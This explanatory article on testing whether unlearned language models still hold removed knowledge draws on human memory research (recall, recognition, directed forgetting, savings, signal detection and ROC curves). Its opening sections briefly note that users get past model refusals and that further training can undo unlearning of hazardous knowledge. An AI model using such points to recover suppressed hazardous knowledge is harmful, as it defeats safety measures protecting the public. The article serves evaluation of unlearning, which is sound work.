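# Recall and recognition tests for knowledge removed from language models

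## What does it mean for a model to still hold removed knowledge?

Memory can be tested by recall, where a person has to produce an answer without seeing it, or by recognition, where they have to pick it out, usually from among wrong answers. People often recognise a name they could not produce a moment earlier, so a failure to recall is weak evidence that the name is gone from their memory. Researchers have run into much the same difficulty with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the facts it picks up end up spread over billions of numerical parameters. Developers sometimes try to remove some of those facts. Someone then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it.

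Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The forget set is the material to be removed, and the retain set is the material to be kept. Residual knowledge is targeted knowledge that the model still holds after the unlearning attempt.

### Why and how developers remove knowledge

The demand for unlearning came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets individuals require companies to delete their personal data. According to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, machine-learning researchers commonly take the article to cover models trained on the data as well, but this reading is still disputed. Copyright brought more pressure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language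 Models*, mention the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. They also mention a 15-million-euro fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned. Another use for unlearning is to remove knowledge of hazardous subjects such as virology and computer intrusion. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without this knowledge can't reveal it even when a user gets past the model's refusals.

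Whether removal has succeeded depends on why the knowledge was removed. A novelist may be content if the model never reproduces her pages. A person who invokes the right to erasure may care about the stored data and hardly at all about what the model outputs. If anyone can download a model's parameters, hazardous knowledge has to be removed from the parameters themselves, because whoever downloads the model can alter it at will.

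The clean way to remove knowledge is to train a new model without the material, but for large models this costs far too much to do on request. Nobody can look up a fact in the parameters and delete it like a row in a database either, so most methods adjust the existing model. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, making the model worse at predicting those texts. Nothing limits the process, and the model soon produces gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a steadier variant, NPO. It treats each forget-set answer as an example of what not to output, without offering a better one, and pushes less and less once the answer has become much less probable than it was in the original model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes on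 the way to an output. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction with a large magnitude, and is designed to leave the activations for other text as they were. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) developed circuit breaking from RMU. This method instead turns the activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that the computation no longer leads to the answer.

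NPO optimises the probability of particular answers, while RMU and circuit breaking optimise internal states. None of these objectives measures whether the stored association has disappeared, so researchers have to test for that separately.

Developers can also keep the material out from the start by filtering the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a model's pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. They kept documents that contained fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was most of them, and used a small classifier to judge the rest. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining corpus.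 They observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model can lack stored knowledge of a subject and still be able to work with it.

According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a lenient filter leaves dangerous text in, while a strict one removes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Still, filtering appears to leave a model in a different condition from unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo unlearning done after pretraining, whereas filtering is more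 resistant to being undone this way.

### Absence, suppression and weakened access

The example throughout is the harmless fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which studied ordinary models rather than unlearned ones. Suppose a developer has tried to remove this fact from a model. A tester then asks the model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it answers "Blur".

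The fact may be absent, so that nothing in the parameters connects Oasis with the club, and "Blur" is a guess at a British band of the right period. Unlearning may instead have caused suppression, where the connection is intact but training has made the original answer less likely, so the next most likely band comes out. Or the problem may be weakened access, where the connection exists and nothing blocks it, but this particular question is a poor cue for it. Weakened access can occur without any unlearning. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that correctly answers where Oasis first played but fails when given the club and asked for the band. Their title contrasts missing knowledge (empty shelves) with knowledge that is out of reach (lost keys), which is close to the distinction psychologists draw in people between availability and accessibility.

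Grading the answer "Blur" as right or wrong does not distinguish between these cases, and a refusal is no more informative. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone could know that a model has lost its information about a person if it declines every question about that person. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that commonly used measures have a similar problem, because they tend to reflect a model's surface behaviour rather than how much knowledge it retains.

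The boundaries are also less sharp than the three names suggest. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from behavioural suppression, through a weakened internal representation, to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based methods at the suppression end. If knowledge can fade by degrees, a model might fail a hard question about the Oasis fact and pass an easy one either because it retains only a faint trace of the fact or because it retains a strong trace that it has trouble retrieving.

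Calderon and colleagues offer a workable definition of holding a fact, based only on behaviour. They give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, either cut off just before the answer or ending in a direct question. They count the fact as encoded if the model supplies the answer in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these two tasks. They count it as known only if the model clears the same threshold on each of four questions, which vary in wording and direction. The "at least one" standard is the relevant one for a removal test, because a single dependable route to the fact is enough to show that something remains. But a model might also meet this standard by guessing. If the answer is "Oasis", for example, a model that never met the fact could sensibly guess it from knowing that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club of the late 1980s and 1990s.

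### The never-trained reference

A model may guess some answers correctly from other knowledge, so a tester needs to know how it would do if it had never seen the material. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the forget set and *A* the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The original model is *A*(*D*), and the never-trained reference is *A*(*D* − *F*), trained the same way on everything except the forget set. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues define it, requires the unlearned model's parameters to follow the same probability distribution as the reference's. Agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this definition. Approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model be close to the reference, under stated assumptions.

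The target is therefore the reference model's score rather than zero. Suppose the reference names Oasis 30 per cent of the time by inferring the answer from what it knows of Manchester. An unlearned model that also does so 30 per cent of the time shows no sign of residual knowledge, but one that never names Oasis has still been affected by the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this over-unlearning. If a model assigns abnormally low probability to certain texts, an observer can infer that it once trained on them.

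Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because retraining without a set of documents removes their influence but guarantees nothing about the model's outputs. A retrained model is therefore a reference for whether that influence is gone, not for whether the outputs are safe. For example, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

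The reference model is also seldom available for large models. It is expensive to build, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors could not build it even with the money, because they have no access to proprietary training data. Xu and colleagues also point out that a request to remove a fact or a skill may not correspond to any known set of records. For example, nobody could list every biography, review and fan page from which a model might have learned where Oasis started. Even with the reference, a tester would still have to decide how to compare the two models, which Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, consider an unsettled problem.

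Most experiments avoid this problem by adding knowledge and then removing it. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and briefly trained an existing model on all of them. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the reference is a model that had the same brief training without those authors, which takes little compute to make. Rezaei and colleagues started from a clean model, trained it on false statements about 50 famous people, and tested whether unlearning would restore what the clean model had known. Such designs are less realistic, because a fact learned from a single source in a short final round of training may be easier to remove than one learned from hundreds of documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, which takes much more compute but provides a rare never-trained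 reference for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

Two other benchmarks are common in this literature. MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and evaluates unlearning on six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces the text word for word and whether it can still answer questions about it. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy from Li and colleagues, consists of four-option questions on subjects adjacent to dangerous ones. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives its current size as about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li and colleagues had no model that had never been trained on the material to compare with, and used 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, as their floor.

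### Four ways to ask about one fact

Tests for residual knowledge fall into four groups, which differ in how much of the answer the tester supplies and whether the tester looks at the model's output.

| Probe | What the model receives | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Whether the model produces "Oasis" |
| Cloze | The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was … | Whether the model continues with "Oasis", or how probable it makes "Oasis", "Blur", "Pulp" and "Radiohead", each scored separately |
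| Recognition | The recall question, followed by: A. Blur, B. Oasis, C. Pulp, D. Radiohead | Whether the model prefers B |
| Latent | The same question or statement | Whether a separate classifier can read the right answer from the model's activations |

A recall probe is the closest to ordinary use. The question-answering part of MUSE is a recall probe that scores the overlap between the model's answer and the true one. A cloze probe resembles the model's training task of continuing a text. When testers score candidates by probability, they have to correct for length, since every extra token makes an answer less probable. Maini and colleagues do this by raising an answer's probability to the power 1/*n*, where *n* is its number of tokens.

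A recognition probe shows the model the right answer among other options, and the model only has to choose it. WMDP counts whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer. A model with no knowledge still picks the right letter a quarter of the time, and badly written options can give the answer away, so testers look at accuracy over many facts rather than at a single item.

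A latent probe examines a model's activations instead of its answers. Because a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a model's activations for half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, then checked whether it could pick out the correct options for the other half. Calderon and colleagues note that it is an open question how reliably such probes capture what a model has stored.

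If the Oasis fact and others like it are truly absent, the model should score the same on each probe as the reference model that was never trained on them. If it instead fails the open questions but picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions far more often than the reference does, it still holds at least some of the facts. These results do not show why it failed to produce them, since a blocked answer and a poor cue would both lead to this pattern, and people who have had nothing removed often show it too.

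## Why can people recognise what they cannot recall?

People usually hold more in memory than they can bring to mind at a given moment. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, measured the difference with word lists. They played tape recordings to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each recording named a series of categories and followed each name with one, two or four words that belonged to it, such as "four-footed animals: cow, rat" or "forms of entertainment: radio, music". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. There were nine kinds of list, combining three lengths (12, 24 or 48 words) with the three category sizes.

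Immediately afterwards, half of the students who had heard a list wrote down what they remembered on blank lines. The other half did so in booklets with the category names printed in them. Both groups had been treated the same way until they opened their booklets, so any difference in their scores had to come from the test, not from what they had learned.

The students with category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference was too small to be reliable on the 12-word list with four words per category. The largest gap was on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them, a difference of 19.8 words or 126 per cent. Students who had started with blank lines then tried again with the category names, and most of them recalled more words than before.

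A student who sees "four-footed animals" might write "cow" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of such guesses from published figures on how often people come up with each word when they hear its category. On the 24-word list with four words per category, students given the category names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words than students without them. Lucky guesses should have added only 0.16 correct words, but students given the names got 1.7 more correct.

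The printed category names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. On lists with more than one word per category, students who remembered any word from a category remembered 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not they had the names.

### Availability and accessibility

Tulving and Pearlstone called information available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if a person can retrieve it under the conditions of a particular test. If a cue helps someone recall a word, the word must already have been available. If they still can't recall it, the word may be gone from memory, or it may need a cue that nobody has tried. Tulving and Pearlstone thought it quite possible that people would have recalled even more words with stronger cues.

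Retrieval also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving gave people three recall tests in a row on the same list, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three.

People can sometimes tell that they have a word in memory before they can produce it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, they feel that they are about to recall the word. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgement that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. This judgement is some evidence that the answer is available, but it can also rest on general knowledge. For example, a baseball fan may expect to recognise a player's name because they know a lot about baseball. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) point out that when such judgements are checked with a multiple-choice test, someone who rightly feels that they don't know an answer may still choose it by chance,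 which makes their judgement look less accurate than it was.

### The two-stage account

A category name helps a person produce a word, while a recognition test shows them the word itself. According to one influential explanation, recall is harder because it has two stages. A person first searches memory for candidates and then checks whether each one is right. Someone asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club might think of several Manchester bands before reaching Oasis and recognising it as the answer. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so the person only has to check it.

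Let *g* be the probability that the search turns up the right word, and *r* the probability that the person recognises the word when they have it in front of them. In the simplest version of the account, the probability of recognition is *r* and the probability of recall is *g* × *r*. If *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the person recognises 80 per cent of the words and recalls 40 per cent. Since *g* can't exceed 1, the probability of recall can't exceed the probability of recognition. The account also implies that people can recognise every word they can recall, because recalling a word includes recognising it.

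*When is recall higher than recognition?* (Tulving, 1968) mentions two other reasons why recognition might be easier. A recognition test narrows the choice to fewer alternatives, and people may need less information to identify a word than to reproduce it. Someone who remembers only that the band's name begins with O can pick Oasis out of four options. A good recognition score can therefore come from a fragment of a memory or from a complete memory that is hard to reach. Tulving and Pearlstone relied on cues for this reason. Both of their groups had to write out the whole word, so any word people recalled with a cue must have been in memory in full.

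### When recall succeeds and recognition fails

Tulving's 1968 experiment produced a result that the simple two-stage account rules out. Sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs of short words, such as "air–port" and "home–stead". They practised until they had gone through the whole list twice in a row, giving the second word of every pair when shown the first. Tulving then gave them a sheet that mixed the 48 second words with 48 others, such as "craft" and "sick", and asked them to tick the words they had learned. There was no time limit.

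On average, participants ticked 43.4 of the 48 words, so they missed nearly five that they had just recalled without a mistake. They also ticked fewer than one wrong word each, which suggests they were cautious. They may have half recognised some of the words they left unticked.

Tulving and Thomson found a much larger effect in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the four steps of their experiment:

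1. Participants studied pairs of weakly related words, such as "whisky–WATER". They had to learn the word in capitals, and knew that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word with a strong link to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. "Water" was often among them.
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they recognised as targets from the first step.
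4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the target.

Participants recognised only 24 per cent of the targets that they had written down themselves, but then recalled 63 per cent of the targets when given the original cues. Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words. In the second and third steps, participants carried out the two-stage account on paper. They searched for a word and found it, but most of the time they still did not recognise it.

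Tulving and Thomson explained it by the encoding specificity principle, which holds that a cue works only if its information was stored with the memory when it formed. Someone who studies the pair "whisky–WATER" stores water as something to drink. The cue "lake" brings up water as something to swim in, which matches the stored memory poorly, so they will have trouble recalling the word.

The principle can easily become circular, because one can explain any cue's failure by supposing that the memory didn't include it. Hannon and Craik tested it more fairly by deciding in advance which contexts matched. They had noticed that Tulving and Thomson's participants recognised some targets, such as "cut", more than half of the time but never recognised others, such as "water". They suspected that the easy targets had kept the same meaning throughout. In their first experiment, people studied a target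 such as "woman" with a word of similar meaning ("milkmaid"), a contrasting word ("groom") or an unrelated one ("floor"), and later generated the target from either "female" or "man".

People recognised 46 per cent of the targets they had generated when both contexts were similar in meaning to the target, and 53 per cent when both contrasted with it. After a contrasting word at study and a similar one later, they recognised only 32 per cent, as the principle predicts. The principle also predicts an equally poor result with the order reversed, but they recognised 46 per cent. Hannon and Craik concluded that matching contexts help, but that recognition also depends on how richly the original context led people to think about the word.

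All of these experiments test memory for whether a word was on a list that the participant had studied shortly before. Participants already knew the word "water" but failed to recognise that it had been on the list. Knowing where Oasis first played is a different kind of memory, because people usually know such facts without remembering when they learned them. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found the same effect in general knowledge. His 54 participants studied no list. They first tried to recognise famous surnames and then to recall the same surnames from cues, and they had failed to recognise 53.4 per cent of the names that they later recalled. For example, a person may not recognise "Cooper" as a famous surname but still recall it when asked for the surname of the author James Fenimore.

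Muter later compared names that many people share, such as Cooper, with names that bring only one person to mind, such as Kierkegaard. *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984) reports that 24 people showed the usual recognition failure for the common names but almost none (1.4 per cent) for the unique ones. This fits a revised two-stage account, in which people recognise a particular meaning rather than a string of letters. For example, "Cooper" on its own may bring the wrong Cooper to mind. According to Ozubko (2021), ideas such as encoding specificity explain why people fail to recognise these words but not how they recall them.

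In each of these cases the recognition test left out a cue that the recall test supplied. Tulving argued in 1968 that people cannot recall more than they recognise when both tests give the same cues, and he was confident that his students would have recognised "port" if the sheet had said "air–port". A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk repeats the whole recall question and adds four names, so a person should normally find it at least as easy. Asking only whether "Oasis" is the name of a famous band drops the Boardwalk cue, and "oasis" is also an ordinary word. Recognition is usually the more sensitive test, but a person who fails it may still produce the answer when given a better cue.

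### Forgetting on instruction

Psychologists can also make a memory harder to recall by asking people to forget it. In the list method of directed forgetting, participants study a list, are told either to remember it or to forget it, and then study a second list. The experimenters then test everyone on both lists. People told to forget the first list usually recall less of it than those told to remember it.

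Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *List-method directed forgetting*, tested how long this effect lasts and whether it extends to recognition. In their first experiment, 400 students at Regensburg University studied 16 German nouns. For half of them, the experimenters then faked a computer crash, said the program had shown the wrong list and asked them to forget it. The other half had to remember the list. Half of each group then studied a second list while the rest counted backwards. The recall test came 30 seconds or 20 minutes later. Before the test, the experimenters admitted that they had staged the crash and that the first list counted after all, so nobody had an obvious reason to withhold words.

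The instruction to forget lowered recall only among students who went on to study a second list. Among students who counted backwards instead and took the test after 30 seconds, those told to forget recalled 57 per cent of the words and those told to remember recalled 55 per cent, a difference well within what chance could produce.

In the second experiment, another 312 students studied two lists of 30 nouns and were again told either to remember or to forget the first. This time, in the test, they saw the nouns from the first list mixed with 30 new ones and had to say which were old. Abel and colleagues scored recognition as the share of old words a student called old minus the share of new words the student called old. The table gives the results from both experiments for students who studied two lists.

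| Test of the first list | Delay | Remember group | Forget group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30 seconds | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Recall | 20 minutes | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Recognition score | 30 seconds | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Recognition score | 20 minutes | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Recognition score | 24 hours | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Recognition scores fell by almost half over a day, so the test was sensitive enough to detect ordinary forgetting. The instruction made no measurable difference at any delay, and a Bayesian analysis put the probability that it had no effect at about 90 per cent. The comparison with recall is less exact than the table suggests, because different students took the two tests, on lists of different lengths. Abel and colleagues also didn't test recall after 24 hours, although two of them had found in earlier work that the loss in recall lasts that long.

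Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, give the usual interpretation that the first list becomes less accessible, not less available. They also report that an instruction to forget can impair recognition, but that the impairment is then often limited to source memory, which is memory for where or when one met an item. A student might recognise a noun but not remember which list it came from. Psychologists describe this as the difference between familiarity and recollection.

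Psychologists still disagree about why recall suffers. Some think that people inhibit the first list while they learn the second, and that seeing a word again releases it. Others think that the instruction to forget changes people's mental context, so their state of mind at the test no longer matches the one in which they studied the first list. Imagining a walk through one's childhood home between two lists similarly lowers recall of the first. But that effect disappears within 20 minutes, while the effect of an instruction to forget persists, so a change of context is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is selective rehearsal, in which people stop going over words they don't expect to need. This should weaken their memory of those words and make them harder to recognise, but Abel and colleagues did not find that.

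Recognition does get worse when the instruction to remember or forget follows each word instead of a whole list. MacLeod (2013), in *The Six R's of Remembering*, attributes this to selective rehearsal, meaning that people never go over the unwanted words enough to store them well. Recall drops under both methods, so a recall test could not tell them apart. The recognition test suggests that people stored the words but can't reach them when the instruction follows a whole list, and barely stored them when it follows each word.

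That inference can be challenged on two grounds. MacLeod thinks selective rehearsal may explain the list method too, because in one of his experiments the loss was especially large for the last few words of the first list, which people had had the least time to rehearse. Anderson and Hanslmayr argue that forgetting single words takes more than neglecting them. People respond more slowly on a second task after an instruction to forget than after an instruction to remember, which suggests that forgetting takes more effort.

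### Savings

A person may fail a recognition test as well and still have something left in memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose book of 1885 reported the earliest experiments on memory, looked for such remnants by relearning. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, counted how many attempts each took, and later memorised the same lists again. If *L* is the effort that a list takes the first time and *L*ₜ the effort that it takes after a delay *t*, the savings are

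*Q* = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*

If a learner needs 20 attempts to learn a list at first and 12 a week later, *Q* is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, so the learner has saved 40 per cent of the attempts. If the learner needs 20 attempts again, *Q* is 0. *Q* can be above 0 even if the learner does not remember having seen the list.

Savings are hard to compare with other measures, since nobody can say whether saving 40 per cent of the effort shows more memory than recalling six words out of ten. The second round may also go faster because the learner has become better at memorising lists in general. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) explains a method that the psychologist Thomas Nelson devised in 1971 to deal with both problems. People learn pairs of a number and a noun, such as 44–book and 96–chair, and return later for a test. The experimenter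 takes the pairs they can no longer recall, leaves some intact and shuffles the others, to make 44–chair and 96–book. People then study the new list and take another test. The numbers and nouns are equally familiar in both sets, but only the unshuffled pairs contain a link that the person once learned. If people do better on those pairs, the difference is savings. The shuffled pairs serve the same purpose as a never-trained reference does in experiments that retrain an unlearned model.

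Nelson used this method and reported in 1978 that people showed savings for pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised. Earlier studies had suggested that recognition was the more sensitive measure. Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's design might have favoured savings, because people tend to do better on the kind of test they have prepared for. Nelson's participants had learned the pairs through recall tests, and he used recall again to measure savings.

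They therefore reversed the bias. Their 35 students learned 20 pairs by choosing the right noun from five options, and returned two, three or four weeks later. By then the students recalled fewer than 20 per cent of the pairs and recognised only 12 to 16 per cent of the rest. After studying the new list once, they recalled 38.3 per cent of the old pairs that they had neither recalled nor recognised, against 25.3 per cent of the comparable shuffled pairs. With unlimited time to answer, this advantage shrank to seven percentage points and was only just statistically significant. Savings were larger for old pairs that the students had recognised but not recalled, at 60 per cent against 27.3 per cent.

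How many pairs people recognise depends a good deal on how hard the test is. Groninger and Groninger printed all 20 numbers and all 20 nouns on one sheet and had students match them up, because showing the correct pairs before the relearning stage could have reminded students of the answers. Matching is harder than choosing among five nouns, so students might have recognised more pairs on an easier test.

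Groninger and Groninger suggest two ways in which savings could arise. A memory may be too weak for recognition, and seeing the pair again may strengthen it enough to be recognised. The larger savings for pairs that students had recognised fit this explanation, since those memories were presumably stronger to begin with. Alternatively, people may recover an old memory aid. Someone who first learned 49–money by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 may not think of it during the tests, but may do so on seeing 49 and "money" together again. In that case the memory was still available, but neither test had provided a good enough cue to retrieve it.

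## What can hit and false-alarm rates show about familiarity and recollection?

A person can recognise something through familiarity, a graded sense of having met it before, or through recollection, the retrieval of specific details. In *Attention, memory and consciousness*, Balota (2026) retells the psychologist George Mandler's 1980 example of someone who sees their butcher on a bus. Away from the shop, they feel sure that they know the face but can't think where from, so they have only familiarity. If they then remember buying sausages from him, they have recollection too.

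Familiarity without recollection can mislead people. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and two colleagues, people read out 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then learned that none of them belonged to anyone famous. Later they judged which names were famous on a list that mixed old names with new ones. People who had listened for a particular digit while reading were more likely to call the old names famous than equally obscure new names, while people who had read with full attention were less likely to do so. The distracted readers apparently found the old names familiar but did not recollect why.

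One way to separate recollection from familiarity is the remember/know test, which asks people who recognise an item whether they remember something specific about meeting it or just know that they met it. Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010), in *Recollection and Familiarity*, defend this method but warn that people sometimes answer "remember" when they can't report any details. Psychologists have therefore also looked for evidence of recollection in the pattern of people's right and wrong answers.

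### Separating memory from willingness to say "old"

In an old/new recognition test, like the one Abel and colleagues gave, the hit rate *H* is the share of old items that people call old, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of new items that they call old. The hit rate means little by itself. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out that someone with total amnesia would get every studied face right by saying "yes" to every face. A language model that agreed with every statement would also get a perfect score on a test that contained only true statements.

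Signal detection theory treats memory as a noisy signal. Every item produces some strength of memory, and old items are stronger on average, but a few new items feel familiar and a few old ones do not. The person sets a criterion and calls an item old if its strength is above that level. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the strengths of old and new items form two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Two formulas then separate sensitivity, *d*′, from the criterion, *c*:

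*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is 0 for someone who can't tell old from new. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for someone who is cautious about saying "old" and negative for someone who says it readily.

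Suppose Anna has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, while Ben has rates of 0.70 and 0.10. Anna recognises more of the old items, but she also calls half of the new ones old. Her *d*′ is 1.28 and Ben's is 1.81, so by this measure Ben has the better memory. Anna's *c* is −0.64 and Ben's is 0.38.

The percentage of correct answers depends on both memory and caution. In Wixted's example, a person with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 is right 84 per cent of the time. Someone with rates of 0.98 and 0.50 is right only 74 per cent of the time, although *d*′ is about 2 for both.

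Abel and colleagues used another common score, hits minus false alarms. Brady, Robinson and colleagues write in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (2022) that this subtraction corrects for guessing only if memories are either complete or absent. The choice of score matters less when the groups have similar false-alarm rates, because every sensible measure then ranks them by their hit rates.

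### From confidence ratings to a curve

Sensitivity also depends on the assumption that old and new items vary equally in strength, and one pair of rates can't show whether they do. Brady and colleagues give an example in which sensitivity ranks two imaginary people wrongly. Tim and John each study 1,000 objects, then judge them alongside 1,000 new ones. Tim has 900 hits and 500 false alarms, the same rates as Anna, and John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms. Sensitivity is 1.28 for Tim and 1.88 for John, and the other common measures also rank John higher. Tim's better memory becomes clear only when his answers include how confident he was.

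For this purpose, people rate each item on a scale, such as 1 for "sure it is new" to 6 for "sure it is old". The tester first counts only the 6s as "old" responses, then the 5s and 6s, and so on. Each cut-off gives another pair of rates. These are Tim's:

| Ratings counted as "old" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
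| 3 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Tim's original answers put him on the fourth row. If he had been one step more cautious, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than John had. Tim's whole curve lies above John's, so he would have more hits than John at any given false-alarm rate.

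The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all these cut-offs. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses old with new. A tester can also estimate it without ratings, by showing one old and one new item together and asking which is old. In this two-option forced choice, the person needs no criterion because they can pick the item that feels stronger.

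The AUC and forced-choice accuracy agree because both equal the chance that a random old item is stronger than a random new one. If the cut-off is set at the strength of one new item, the hit rate is the share of old items stronger than that item. The AUC is the average of these hit rates when each new item sets the cut-off in turn. When Brady and colleagues simulated the forced-choice test, Tim chose correctly 87.8 per cent of the time and John 78.9 per cent. Joining the points in Tim's table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.88.

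The shape of the curve also shows whether old and new items vary equally. Researchers replot it as a z-ROC, with *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). If old and new items vary equally, *z*(*H*) equals *d*′ + *z*(*F*), and the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. Measured slopes are usually lower. *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, 1994) cites several experiments with slopes of 0.7 to 0.8. On the ordinary plot, such a curve is lopsided, with its left-hand end pushed up. Pratte and colleagues (2010) showed that this asymmetry is not an artifact of averaging different people's data.

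### Two explanations for the lopsided curve

In Yonelinas's dual-process model, a person recollects an old item with probability *R* and then calls it old with high confidence, however cautious they are. When recollection fails, they fall back on familiarity, which follows the simple theory with equal spreads. The model assumes that people don't recollect new items. Its two equations are

*H* = *R* + (1 − *R*) Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

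*F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ reverses *z*, turning a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. Here *d*′ and *c* describe familiarity alone. Recollection adds hits without adding false alarms, and it makes the most difference when the criterion is strict and familiarity contributes few hits. This lifts the left-hand end of the curve.

The unequal-variance model has only one dimension of strength, on which old items vary more than new ones. People may have paid more attention to some items than to others while studying, for instance, so that some gained more strength. If new items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and old items have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then

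*z*(*H*) = (μ + *z*(*F*)) / σ

The z-ROC is a straight line with slope 1/σ, which is below 1 whenever old items vary more than new ones. This wider spread makes some old items very strong, which also raises the left-hand end of the curve.

An example shows how hard it is to tell the models apart. Let *R* be 0.3 and the *d*′ of familiarity be 1. At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, familiarity alone would give a hit rate of 0.39, so the total hit rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39, or about 0.57. At a false-alarm rate of 0.50, familiarity alone would give 0.84, and the total is about 0.89. Between these points, *z*(*H*) rises from 0.18 to 1.22 while *z*(*F*) rises from −1.28 to 0, a slope of about 0.81. An unequal-variance model with σ = 1.23 and μ = 1.51 passes through both points.

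| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, dual-process | Hit rate, unequal-variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models differ noticeably only at very strict criteria. With 100 new items, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 is a single response, so measuring that part of the curve takes a great many trials. Forced choice doesn't distinguish the models, because both predict about 83 per cent correct. Computing *d*′ from one pair of rates is also unreliable, because in this example the simple formula gives 1.46 at the stricter of the two matched points and 1.22 at the looser one, although the person's memory is the same.

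### Yonelinas's experiments

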